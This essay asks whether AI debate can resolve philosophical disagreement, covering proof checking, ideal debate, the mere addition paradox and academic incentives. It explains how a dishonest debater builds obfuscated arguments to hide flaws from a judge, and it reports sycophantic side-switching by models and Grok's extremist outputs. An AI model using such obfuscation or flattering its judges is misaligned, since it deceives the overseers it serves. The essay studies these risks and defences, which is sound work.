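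An unappealing view can still be true, but the difficulty of imagining success is weak evidence that success is impossible, since people often fail to imagine a discovery before someone makes it. Even if primitivism is too strong, though, the labour estimate is doubtful. AI debaters learn to argue from human philosophy, so they use its methods. One of these is reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Helton cites Sarah McGrath's argument that people who use this method may never agree, because they can start from different judgements and resolve conflicts among those judgements differently. Faster reasoning would help each person reach a consistent position sooner, but their positions could still differ.

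AI systems could use some of their labour to find better methods. Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan by Carl Shulman to train several systems that reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. Developers would test them on questions with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and forecasting, and then put philosophical questions to whichever system did best. This would at least give philosophers some evidence about which ways of reasoning work. But Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the plan could fail because the best way to forecast an election may not be the best way to find out what is morally right, particularly if moral knowledge depends on starting with the right intuitions.

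### Does faster criticism find flaws sooner?

Wei Dai's argument from the slowness of philosophy is about how long it takes to become confident in an answer. A proposed formal solution to a philosophical problem looks right at first, but deeper examination reveals a flaw. Dai's examples come from theories of rational choice and from Solomonoff induction, a mathematical rule for making predictions that gives more weight to simpler hypotheses. He doesn't know of any such solution that has held up over time. A defender of these theories can reply that they are useful within limits, as Newton's physics is. Dai answers that people can see the theories go wrong on some questions but can't say exactly where they are reliable.

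Whether faster criticism would shorten the delay depends on what causes the delay. Russell published his stopped-clock example in 1948, but most philosophers began to abandon the definition of knowledge as justified true belief only after Gettier's paper of 1963. For 15 years they had a counterexample in print without recognising that it refuted the definition. AI critics could produce a counterexample in minutes and explain why it matters, but the judge would still have to recognise that they were right.

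A proposal that survives criticism deserves much more confidence only if the critics were likely to find any flaw it had. Suppose a proposal has a 50 per cent chance of being sound, and critics never reject a sound one. If they catch 90 per cent of flawed proposals, a survivor has a 91 per cent chance of being sound. If they catch only 30 per cent, its chance is 59 per cent. A weekend of AI criticism can replace decades of human criticism only if it is at least as likely to catch flaws. Researchers could test this by giving the AI critics old proposals whose flaws took years to emerge and were not described in the models' training data.

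AI systems also produce new proposals, which critics have to examine. Dai warns that AI could slow philosophy down in absolute terms by generating plausible arguments and convincing people they are sound. In that case, extra labour would add to the backlog of undetected errors.

### Mathematics has a checker

Mathematics is also a priori, and recent results there support the claim that AI can speed up a priori work. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results, each solving a long-standing open problem or making substantial progress on one. Quartz (2026) reported that the problems had all been open for at least ten years. OpenAI also released the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, with no steps marked as unfinished. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, many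 with machine-checked proofs.

A proof checker removes much of the delay that Dai describes. Once it accepts a proof, readers still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended problem, but they do not have to look for mistakes in every step. Without a proof checker, verification takes much longer, even in mathematics. When OpenAI tried another set of ten research-level problems in February, it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

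Philosophers can use the same software, but it would check only part of a typical philosophical argument. Clay and Ontiveros give an example that a simple reasoning program could handle.

1. There could be a physical duplicate of me that is not conscious.
2. If so, eliminative materialism (roughly, the view that there are no mental states as people ordinarily understand them) is false.
3. So eliminative materialism is false.

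The program can immediately confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, but it can't show that the first premise, that zombies are possible, is true. Philosophers dispute that premise far more than mathematicians dispute their axioms.

The lack of a checker also makes it harder to train AI systems to do philosophy well. Dai's *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* compares the problem to the trouble that image generators had with hands, which often came out with four or six fingers. Anyone could see the mistake, and developers could take more photographs of hands to train on. Good philosophy is scarcer and takes a long time to produce, and people cannot easily tell whether a system is getting better at it. Dai later noted that image generators had become much better at hands.

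Some philosophical questions have a part that a computer can check, such as whether several appealing principles about the value of future populations contradict one another. Once someone has stated the principles formally, more labour and speed should help about as much as they do in mathematics. If the principles conflict, philosophers must still decide which one to give up, and Lean cannot check that decision.

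## Ask what a full search for counterarguments would settle

When several appealing principles about future populations conflict, philosophers decide which one to give up by looking for objections to each. They have surely missed some. AI debaters could search far more thoroughly, which would help if a dispute remains open because philosophers haven't found an objection.

### Objections that nobody has raised

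Many people who could have become philosophers took up other work, and some philosophers died young. According to its abstract on PhilArchive, Nathan Ballantyne's *Counterfactual Philosophers* (2014) argues that thinking about these missing philosophers can lead people to give up philosophical beliefs. *Is there a problem of counterfactual philosophers?* (Pigliucci 2012) reports an earlier talk in which Ballantyne set out the argument.

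1. A philosopher believes something on the strength of her best arguments.
2. Many people who share her methods could easily have been philosophers, but are not.
3. If a group of them had examined her arguments and told her what they thought, she would very likely have a defeater, meaning a rational reason to abandon the belief.
4. So she should take seriously the possibility that her belief is not rational.

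Ballantyne considers several replies a philosopher might give. People who share her methods might agree with her, but he doubts that shared methods guarantee agreement. She might think her argument is conclusive, but then she needs reasons to think so. She might also hope that other absent philosophers would have answered the objections. In a review of *Knowing Our Limits*, the 2019 book that develops Ballantyne's argument, Fantl (2020) explains that this hope does not restore her confidence, because if she can imagine both good objections and good answers to them, she should be unsure which would win.

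Pigliucci asked Ballantyne "so what?" at the talk, since absent philosophers do not exist, nobody can hear their objections, and living philosophers can only go on answering one another. AI debaters would weaken this response because they could produce some of the missing objections. A belief that survived those objections would deserve more confidence than it does now. The debaters would probably not produce all of them, though, since they learn philosophy from the people who did become philosophers, and copies of one model may all overlook the same objection.

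A person who cannot answer a new objection does not always have to change their mind. Fantl's example is a trick proof that 2 = 1. Someone who cannot find the mistake can still be sure there is one, because everything else they know about numbers counts against the conclusion. Fantl thinks some controversial beliefs may also have enough support to justify keeping them despite unanswered objections. A judge in an AI debate could therefore be right to vote against a debater whose last point went unanswered. But a prejudiced judge could give the same reason for ignoring a good objection, and a reader who sees only the vote cannot tell the two cases apart.

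### What would an ideal debate settle?

Van Inwagen's ideal debate removes the practical limits on the search for counterarguments. A proponent presents an argument to a neutral audience of ideal agnostics, while an ideal critic points out every weakness. According to the lecture summary in the Gifford Archives, the argument fails if the proponent cannot convince this audience "given world enough and time". Van Inwagen chose a neutral audience because he thought requiring an argument to convert a determined opponent was too demanding.

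He claims that no argument for a substantive philosophical conclusion passes even this easier test. According to the abstract of McGrath and Kelly (2017), *Are There any Successful Philosophical Arguments?*, he first defends the test and then infers from disagreement among philosophers that their arguments fail it. He reasons that if a well-known argument could convert an ideal audience, many more real philosophers would probably accept its conclusion.

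McGrath and Kelly object that the test fails for the best possible arguments. Suppose an argument starts from premises no rational person doubts and reaches its conclusion by obvious steps. An ideally rational person would already have drawn the conclusion, so there would be no ideal agnostic to convert. A defender can answer that the audience need only be fair and intelligent, and may not have thought about the argument yet. This makes the test usable again, but its result then depends on how ideal the audience is.

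The inference from disagreement is also open to question. Ballantyne (2013), in *Knockdown Arguments*, defines a knockdown argument as one that a person would be strongly irrational not to accept if they understand it and have no reason to doubt that they do. Such an argument may still fail to produce agreement, because philosophical arguments are easy to misunderstand and philosophers may not be experts on which substantive theses are true. Ballantyne therefore suspends judgement on whether knockdown arguments in philosophy would bring widespread agreement if they existed. If he is right, the survey results are weaker evidence against the existence of such arguments than van Inwagen supposes.

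Ballantyne also points out that a knockdown argument can have a false conclusion. Before Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity, physicists plausibly had knockdown arguments that an invisible substance, the ether, carried light waves. An ideal debate in 1900 might have convinced every neutral listener that the ether existed, because the decisive considerations were not yet available.

*Evil and Philosophical Failure* also criticises van Inwagen's test, objecting that a test which every argument fails is of little interest, and proposes one that allows degrees of success. A test of this kind suits AI debate better, since a debater can raise a judge's confidence from 50 to 70 per cent without fully convincing them. AI debate also differs from van Inwagen's test in that the judge hears only one exchange, whereas his proponent has to be ready for everything the critic could say.

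### One path through the tree

The possible arguments on a question form a tree. Each statement is a branching point, and each reply to it starts a new branch. Suppose that a debate has eight turns, with ten sensible things to say at each. The tree then contains

10⁸ = 100,000,000

complete debates. A judge who spent ten minutes on each, for 1,800 hours a year, would need about 9,300 years to read them all.

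Proving that one side can always win takes less reading. That side needs only one good statement at each of its four turns, but must be ready for all ten replies at each of its opponent's four turns. So the judge would have to read 10⁴ = 10,000 debates, which would take just under a year.

In an AI debate, the judge reads a single path of eight statements. If a skilled opponent's best attack fails, the others would have failed too, so the judge doesn't need to hear them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One debater writes a large program and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value, and the programmer defends it by tracing what it does. The reviewer then disputes one step of the trace, which relies on a library of existing code. The programmer cites the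 library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the program runs on a different version of the library. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the program.

This saving depends on how well the debaters know the branches they leave out. The original theory of debate assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Under that assumption, a judge with modest resources can reward correct answers to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time. Real debaters have limits and can miss the best reply. When one does, a bad argument wins, and the transcript doesn't show that a better reply existed.

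A debate must also end at a question the judge can answer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes debates that break a problem into simpler and simpler parts until they reach one that a human can judge. Debaters on the case of the couple whose child would have a life barely worth living also soon reach a simple question, but the judge cannot look up the answer.

### Flaws that nobody can find

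An obfuscated argument is a long argument with a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with human debaters and judges and found that people could make such arguments in ordinary language.

They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number of more than 600 digits. A quick mathematical test shows it has prime factors smaller than itself, but finding them would take an infeasible amount of computation. A dishonest debater who claims it has none can pick a number X and argue as follows.

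1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X.
2. It has no prime factor greater than X.
3. So it has no prime factors.

The honest debater knows that one of the premises is false but cannot tell which. If the debate moves to the first premise, the dishonest debater can split that range of numbers in two and make the same kind of claim about each half. Almost every step the judge checks will be correct. The honest debater can still point to the quick test, but the dishonest one can reply that the proof behind the test must also contain an error. Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would succeed, because the judge could learn that finding factors is much harder than checking the test. They offer it as a simple model of more natural cases.

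They also give a general recipe. The dishonest debater chooses a claim that would probably be true if its answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It asserts the claim, uses it to support its answer, then repeats the process. If its answer is wrong and it makes ten such independent claims, the chance that all ten are true is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The debater has therefore almost certainly gained at least one false premise to build on, but does not know which of its claims are false.

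Barnes and Christiano say they could construct arguments of this kind for every physics question they were studying. Honest arguments on the same questions could look much the same. In two partly completed honest examples, the debaters had made around 30 claims each, and where they disagreed most over a final claim, one side was roughly 100 per cent confident and the other 96 per cent. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99 per cent sure to favour the honest side.

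They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only when random checks would expose it if it were wrong. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the judge checks 20 at random. If a single bad step invalidates the argument, the judge has a 2 per cent chance of finding it. If the conclusion fails only when 200 steps are bad, the judge would find at least one of them about 99 per cent of the time.

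Some philosophical works are long enough to hide a flaw in this way. Spinoza's *Ethics* derives hundreds of propositions from definitions and axioms, and a reader can be confident that its conclusions are false without knowing where it goes wrong. AI debaters could write such works in minutes. But hidden flaws do not explain the dispute over zombies, because philosophers can say exactly which premise of that argument they reject.

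### How prover-estimator debate handles hidden flaws

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate in which the honest side does not have to find the flaw. One debater (the prover) defends an answer, and the other (the estimator) says how likely each part of the defence is to be true.

1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator gives a probability for the claim in question.
2. The prover breaks the claim into subclaims.
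3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
4. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether the figure is too high or too low.
5. The two repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach something that a human can judge.

Apart from a payment for its opening answer, the prover earns rewards by catching mistakes in the estimates. In each round its reward is proportional to

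s × (v − p)

Here p is the probability the estimator gave the claim earlier, and v is 1 if the claim turns out true given the answers to its subclaims and 0 if it turns out false. The procedure draws those answers at random from the estimator's latest probabilities. In the last round, the human's judgement supplies v instead. The prover sets s to 1 to mark p as too low, −1 to mark it as too high and 0 to mark it as about right. If p is 0.3 and v averages 0.9, a prover that chose s = 1 gains 0.6 on average. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

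Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator can give each a 90 per cent chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimate is wrong by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides a flaw in the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover therefore gains very little from an argument that confuses both sides.

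An honest prover pays for this protection. The estimator can cast doubt on a sound argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many of its parts, so the argument must be able to tolerate small doubts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. Let ε be the largest chance that the answer to any one subclaim is wrong. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε and however the errors are related,

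probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

Their example is a claim that most studies support a drug. Suppose 400 of 600 studies find it works. The majority disappears if 100 of those 400 are wrong. If a random 100 are wrong, each of the 400 has a one in four chance of being wrong, so ε = ¼. The majority is then certain to disappear, so ρ = 4. If each study had only a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority would be at most 4 per cent.

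An argument that needs all its premises is more fragile. With ten premises and a 1 per cent chance of error in each, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 10 per cent, so ρ = 10. In the older form of debate that splits claims into subclaims, the opponent chooses which subclaim to challenge. If each claim has q subclaims and the debate has d rounds, an opponent who chooses at random needs about q^d debates to catch a single hidden flaw. Prover-estimator debate needs about ρ^d debates to produce a useful training signal. With ten subclaims and eight rounds, both forms need about 100 million debates if ρ = 10, but prover-estimator debate needs only about 65,000 if ρ = 4.

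These figures do not include the computation each debate requires. The estimator's computation grows with 2³ᑫ, which is more than a billion when q = 10, so the prover can use only a few subclaims per round. The guarantees also concern average rewards over many questions and do not ensure that the judge is right about each one. An earlier preprint's definition of stability caused an error in its main theorem, and three of the researchers later found and fixed the error.

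If the prover cannot find a stable argument, it will tend to lose even when its conclusion is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their procedure cannot distinguish true from false conclusions when the arguments are unstable. Such a loss therefore means that the prover has not established its conclusion, not that the conclusion is false.

### Do philosophical arguments meet the condition?

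Many do not meet it well. Philosophers like short deductive arguments in which every premise is necessary. The zombie argument has three premises, so ρ = 3, which seems low. But a defender has to support each premise with further arguments. If those also have three premises each, four levels of argument rest on 3⁴ = 81 basic claims. A 1 per cent doubt about each could then add up to an 81 per cent doubt about the conclusion.

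Arguments that combine many considerations are more stable. An atheist might cite suffering, the variety of religions and the success of natural explanations, and still have most of the case if one of them failed. Stability still helps only when the doubts about each consideration are small. If each has a 30 per cent chance of being mistaken and ρ = 4, the upper limit on the chance of error is 120 per cent, which rules nothing out.

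The more serious difficulty is that the mathematics treats human judgement of the last step as correct. That is reasonable if the human is checking the version of a software library. In philosophy, the last step may be the premise that people have disputed for centuries, and the procedure will then reward the debaters for agreeing with whatever the judge believes.

### A complete map of one paradox

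Pigliucci thinks philosophy advances by exploring a space of possible positions, ruling out inadequate ones and refining promising ones. The mere addition paradox, from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, is small enough to show what a map of such a space looks like.

World A contains 1,000 people at welfare level 100, where zero marks a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding. World A+ contains the same people, equally well off, and another 1,000 at level 40. The additional people have lives worth living, and their existence affects nobody else. In world B, all 2,000 people are at level 75. Compared with A+, B has more total welfare (150,000 instead of 140,000), a higher average (75 instead of 70) and no inequality.

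Four premises lead from these worlds to a conclusion that most people dislike.

1. A+ is at least as good as A, because it only adds worthwhile lives.
2. B is better than A+.
3. If B is better than A+, and A+ is at least as good as A, then B is better than A.
4. The same reasoning applies again to B and to every later world.

Each repetition doubles the population and reduces welfare by a quarter. After 16 repetitions, there are about 65.5 million people at welfare level 1. Premises 1 to 4 imply that this world, Z, is better than A. This is a form of what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a population with excellent lives is worse than some much larger one whose lives are barely worth living.

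The table lists the main ways to avoid the conclusion, with a reason for each and its drawback. It has no row for denying premise 4, because that means denying one of the first three premises at some later point.

| Way out | Reason for it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deny premise 1 | A+ has a lower average and more inequality than A | Worthwhile lives make the world worse, although nobody loses anything |
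| Deny premise 2, at least somewhere in the sequence | Lives above a certain quality are worth more than any number below it | At some point a modest fall in quality outweighs any number of extra lives, even though the change helps the worse-off |
| Deny premise 3 | Different things matter when people compare different pairs of worlds | "Better than" can go round in a circle, so there may be no best world to choose |
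| Accept that Z is better than A | People picture huge numbers badly and may underrate modest lives | Enough lives that are barely worth living outweigh any number of excellent ones |

Philosophers have examined these ways out of the paradox in detail. The encyclopedia entry *Mere addition paradox* lists Larry Temkin's 1987 article on intransitivity, which concerns premise 3, and Torbjörn Tännsjö's *Why We Ought to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2002).

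Someone who denies premise 1 because A+ has a lower average also faces a harder case. Adding one person at level −100 to A would leave the average at about 99.8, while adding 1,000 people at level 40 would lower it to 70. On the average view, adding the one miserable person is better than adding the thousand whose lives are worth living. A defender can avoid this by saying instead that nobody can rank A and A+. That also blocks the argument, but it doesn't help anyone who has to choose between them.

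Premise 2 has a similar history of objection and reply. James Griffin suggested that somewhere in the sequence there may be a world, J, whose lives are better than any number of lives in the next world, K. Rendall argues that adding new people to J makes this ranking untenable, because they have preferences of their own. Griffin's suggestion may work for a direct comparison of J with K, but the comparison in the paradox is between K and J+, which contains the original people and the newcomers, and the newcomers are better off in K.

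Suppose AI debaters complete this map and two judges agree with every entry. Each judge then scores the drawbacks from 1 to 10, where 10 is the hardest to accept.

| Way out | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Deny premise 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Deny premise 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Deny premise 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Accept that Z is better than A | 7 | 3 |

The first judge denies premise 1, and the second accepts the repugnant conclusion. Neither has overlooked an objection or made a logical mistake. Ballantyne notes that van Inwagen and the philosopher David Lewis both work this way, comparing the advantages and disadvantages of theories instead of looking for knockdown arguments. The verdict depends on how well the judge weighs them.

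A fuller search could still change the scores. If a debater proved that every theory that avoids Z leads to something equally repugnant, the second judge's choice would look better to the first. The proof would remove the main reason to reject one of the four options, though it would refute none of them. A new argument could also make a way of avoiding Z harder to accept, as the miserable person does for the average view. These discoveries would help most when two options are close, and least when a judge finds one implication intolerable.

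### How to tell a new objection from an old one

A model can express one objection in hundreds of ways, so counting the objections in a transcript doesn't show how much of the tree the debaters have searched. For each objection, a reader should write down which premise or inference it attacks and what reason it gives. "The newcomers drag down the average" and "A+ is worse because its typical life is worse" attack premise 1 for much the same reason. "A life improves the world only if its welfare is above 50" also attacks premise 1, but for a reason that would apply even if everyone in A were at level 20 and the newcomers raised the average.

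The next check is whether the old reply also answers the new objection. The case of the miserable person is a problem for both versions of the objection about averages, so the second version adds nothing. The case does not work in the same way against the threshold of 50, because on that view adding someone at level −100 need not look better than adding someone at level 40. A defender of premise 1 needs a different case, such as one miserable newcomer compared with a great many people at level 40, whose small shortfalls could add up to something worse. If the other side has to find a new case, revise a premise or accept another unwelcome conclusion, the objection is probably new to the debate. The reader would have to search the literature or ask a specialist to find out whether it is new to philosophy.

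Ecologists have a method that can help estimate how many objections remain. To count the fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose that one search finds 20 distinct objections, a separate search finds 25, and 10 appear in both. The estimated total is

20 × 25 / 10 = 50

The two searches together found 35 objections, so about 15 are still missing. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent and that every objection is equally easy to find. Two copies of the same model would tend to find the same objections, which would make the estimate too low. The searches would also both miss hard-to-find objections more often than easy ones, so 15 is best treated as a minimum.

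## Compare the incentives of philosophers and AI systems

A philosopher who discovers a serious flaw in a view she has defended for twenty years may keep quiet about it or publish a slightly adjusted version of the view. If incentives like hers explain much of the disagreement in philosophy, AI debaters might do better because they have no careers to protect, although the companies that build them have their own interests.

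### How a career could prevent agreement

Journals favour new arguments, so a philosopher who comes to accept the common view has little to submit. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021) examines how peer review pushes scientists towards some questions and away from others, and argues that reviewing work after its completion encourages risky projects. Philosophy journals also review completed papers, and philosophers probably risk less than scientists when they pursue a bold thesis. A biologist's hypothesis may fail in the laboratory, but no experiment will stop a philosopher from finishing a paper defending a surprising claim. This extension from science to philosophy is a guess. *What Incentive Structures Do to Political Philosophy* (2026) describes intense competition and pressure to publish in political philosophy, but does not claim that the work there has got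 worse.

Reputation may also tie people to their positions. In an essay for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, Bright and Heesen describe how success compounds, as when a writer whose article does well finds it easier to persuade an editor to take the next one. Someone known for a position will presumably get more invitations to defend it, and would lose more by abandoning it.

The evidence on how much conceding in public harms philosophers is mostly anecdotal, and some of the best-known anecdotes suggest that it does little harm. Frank Jackson devised a famous argument against physicalism, about a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has never seen any, and later rejected its conclusion. Hilary Putnam helped to found functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do, and then became one of its critics. Both remained highly respected,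 though changing sides might hurt a junior lecturer more.

Figures on how often philosophers change their minds would help. PhilPeople, which hosts the 2020 PhilPapers survey results, compares the answers that the same people gave in 2009 and 2020. But the percentage of the group that favours an answer can stay the same while many of its members change their minds. If 60 of 100 philosophers accept moral realism, and 12 give it up while 12 others adopt it, the total is still 60 even though 24 people have changed their minds. Even a full count of these changes would not explain why the other philosophers kept their views. A better test would be whether philosophers change their minds less often about questions on which they have published.

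The surveys give some reason to doubt that fear of conceding in public explains much of the disagreement. Respondents could keep their answers private, and so drop a view without losing face, but they still divided on nearly every big question. A career might also shape private opinions, but that effect would be hard to tell apart from myside bias.

Specialisation could mean that rival schools never have to persuade each other. In *Conversational Disciplines*, the sociologist Kieran Healy argues that an academic field can function despite lasting disagreement about its big questions as long as its members agree on how to evaluate contributions. They learn those standards mainly in graduate school and later apply them as reviewers and editors. Healy thinks debates often end because people exhaust the topic, get bored, or retire and make way for others with different interests, so the end of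 a dispute may not mean that one side has won.

A referee trained in one school of philosophy may take its assumptions for granted and reject papers that start from a rival's. G. A. Cohen's observation about Oxford and Harvard suggests that training shapes philosophers' opinions, but it is one man's recollection and doesn't concern refereeing. In *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?*, Heesen and Bright propose abolishing peer review before publication. They find that the effects would be positive or neutral wherever present evidence allows a reasonably confident judgement. But they discuss science as a whole, and the evidence that philosophy's referees favour their own school is still largely anecdotal.

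### How careers may help

Incentives that prevent agreement can still help inquiry. Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a community may do better if some members pursue the less promising approach, and that the desire for credit can lead them to do so.

Suppose that 12 researchers can choose between two approaches to a problem. The first has a 60 per cent chance of success and the second a 30 per cent chance, however many people work on each. If all 12 care only about being on the likelier path, they all choose the first, and the community has a 60 per cent chance of an answer. Now suppose that everyone on a successful approach shares equal credit for it. The researchers will spread out until neither approach offers a better return:

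0.6 / 8 = 0.3 / 4 = 0.075

Eight choose the first approach and four choose the second. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.4 × 0.7) = 72 per cent. Michael Strevens (2003) made a related case for science's priority rule, which credits a discovery to whoever makes it first.

In Kevin Zollman's simulations of research networks, members test rival options and share results with their neighbours. In some conditions, networks with more connections agree sooner but are more likely to settle on the worse option.

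For example, a new drug might cure 60 per cent of patients and the old one 50 per cent, but nobody yet knows the new drug's rate. In a trial of ten patients, the new drug has about a 17 per cent chance of curing four or fewer and looking worse. If every doctor relies on that trial, they may all abandon the better drug, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If two groups run separate ten-patient trials, the chance that both are misled is under 3 per cent.

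One reason to value stubborn philosophers is that the objections to a theory may be mistaken, so it is useful for somebody to keep working on it after most people have given up. Kaufman, in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, complains that refuted theories keep returning, and gives functionalism as an example. Several readers reply that functionalism never went away.

The models of Kitcher and Strevens assume that people can eventually recognise success. The researchers in the example get credit when an approach works, and others can then adopt it. Philosophers, however, get credit for publishing a good paper, usually long before anyone knows whether its thesis is true. Credit may therefore lead them to spread out over rival positions without ever leading them to converge on one.

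AI debate has the opposite weakness, because a debater gains nothing by developing a neglected position unless it wins with that position. If developers train each generation of debaters on the arguments that won in the previous one, an early mistake could become permanent, as the doctors' mistake did.

### What philosophers say their work is for

In 2026, a public argument among philosophers about using AI in their research exposed a conflict between finding answers and rewarding people. In August, the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article that Anthropic's model Claude had mostly written. Goldstein explains in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article* that he supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors. Later that month, the journal banned AI-authored content. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit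 AI-Authored Content* quotes the journal's reason, which is that journals identify talented researchers as well as spread new knowledge, and there are few other ways to identify those researchers. Under this policy, the journal could reject a sound argument because an AI wrote it.

Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* reports that *Ethics*, another leading journal, does not consider papers by AI systems and treats presenting AI-generated objections as one's own as plagiarism. Authors must disclose any AI-generated content they use. A philosopher may therefore get less credit for a decisive objection if an AI system found it, which weakens the incentive to use AI to search for one.

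Authors may respond to restrictions on AI by hiding their use of it. In the comments on Leiter Reports' *A public choice analysis of the new AI policy* (2026), the philosopher Nicolas Delon worries that disclosure will prejudice referees and so give authors a reason not to disclose. A reader of Daily Nous cites research by He and Bu, who found that only 76 of about 75,000 academic papers disclosed AI assistance. Delon's post *Publishing Without Romance* suggests that such restrictions may protect established academics, though he says he is not sure he endorses the theory. Berggren, in *An Interest-Group Theory of AI-Tool Governance in Science*, suggests that researchers who gain less from AI may push for limits on its use to hold back their rivals.

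Other participants disagreed about whether philosophy aims at answers. In *Is it irresponsible for academics to refuse to use AI?*, Bloom reports that the philosopher N. Ángel Pinillos asked why philosophy should differ from medicine, where a journal would be making a grave error if it rejected a paper with a cure for a deadly disease because an AI system had written it. Some philosophers replied that their subject is more like a conversation or a game, and one compared using AI to looking up the day's Wordle answer. Kaufman thinks that philosophy resembles literature more than science, and that a philosopher's history and voice are part of what makes the work valuable.

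If Kaufman is right, even a perfectly accurate verdict would not replace what philosophers do. But someone who consults an AI debate wants to know what to believe, which is separate from the pleasure of working it out. One reply to Kaufman suggests a modest role for AI that both sides might accept. AI could discover smaller truths, such as an unexpected consequence of a well-known view, and leave people to choose their starting points.

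Eric Schwitzgebel's objection to AI-written philosophy concerns trust more directly. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) reports his argument that human authorship is evidence that a text deserves attention, because an expert's choice of words reflects knowledge the expert may not be aware of. One reader replies that acceptance by a demanding journal is already such strong evidence that authorship adds little. A debate transcript has neither an expert author nor a journal behind it, so a reader has to rely on the record of the procedure that produced it.

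Schuklenk (2026), in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, argues that editors should judge only the work and leave hiring committees and funders to decide who deserves credit for it. AI debate already separates judging the work from assigning credit, because nobody's career depends on the transcript. This is an advantage over academic philosophy if nothing else biases the debaters.

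### What takes the place of a career

An AI debater has no tenure or early books to defend. In debate training, its reward depends on the judge's vote, but developers usually start with a model they have already trained for other purposes. They decide what character it should have, which topics it should avoid and how readily it should agree with users. The philosopher Amanda Askell leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character.

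Thousands of philosophers have different careers, which bias them in different ways. A developer's choice affects every copy of a model at once, so any error it causes will be systematic.

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how suddenly a system's political answers can change. Prindle Institute's *Grok, Is This True?* reports that in May 2025 Grok repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when replying to posts about unrelated subjects such as baseball. When asked why, Grok said its creators had instructed it to accept the claims as true. A chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system's instructions. In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and Musk said it had been "too eager to please". These failures were obvious, but a slight preference for one side of a moral dispute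 would be much harder to notice.

Commercial interests could also affect philosophical answers. A company that sells AI systems has a stake in whether they are conscious, because people might think it wrong to own or delete a conscious system. In the comments on Kaufman's post, a mathematician who works in AI says that developers deliberately train models to deny being conscious, for practical reasons, and that it would be very easy to train one to insist that it is conscious. This is one person's claim and may not be true of every developer. But if training can easily produce either answer, a judge can't learn much from a model's answer about whether it is conscious.

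Developers can also influence the arguments philosophers write. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* describes how a company could fund philosophers who sincerely hold views that suit it, for instance that a world without work can still be meaningful. Even if every article were sound, the literature as a whole would lean toward the company's views. AI debaters trained on this literature would have more good arguments for the company's side.

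AI debaters have a reason to please their judges, much as commercial AI systems have a reason to please users. Carro and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on 145 moral and other contested questions. After finding out which answer each model usually gave, they described a judge whose outlook conflicted with that answer and let the model choose a side. One model that usually put duty ahead of retribution, for example, faced a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side that would suit the judge, but rarely switched when the researchers gave no description of the judge. The instructions did ask the models to persuade, so switching may have been a sensible way to win. Even so, a debater's choice of side may reveal more about the judge it expects than about the question.

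Assigning sides prevents this but doesn't make the contest equal. All four models were more persuasive when arguing for their usual answer. If training produced a model's usual answer, the model may argue less effectively for the opposite one even when it is trying to win.

### Signs that a debater is defending a trained position

The simplest test is to have the same model argue both sides many times against the same opponent and count how often it concedes an important point. For example, researchers could run 50 debates on each side of the question "Could an AI system be conscious?", with models from two developers.

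| Model | Concedes when arguing yes | Concedes when arguing no | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 of 50 (60%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 50 points |
| Model B | 18 of 50 (36%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 6 points |

Model A's gap alone would prove little. A good debater should concede more often when it has the worse case, so the gap might only mean that the arguments for "yes" are weaker. Model B makes that explanation less likely, because it faced the same question and opponent and conceded about equally often on both sides. A 50-point gap in both models could mean that the arguments are unequal, or that both developers trained their models to favor the same answer.

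The timing of concessions helps distinguish these explanations. A debater that gives up a point after a specific objection may be responding to the argument. But if it opens its case for "yes" by saying that AI systems are of course not conscious, it can't be responding to its opponent, who hasn't said anything yet. Warnings and refusals that appear on only one side are also suspicious, because they too may not be responses to an argument.

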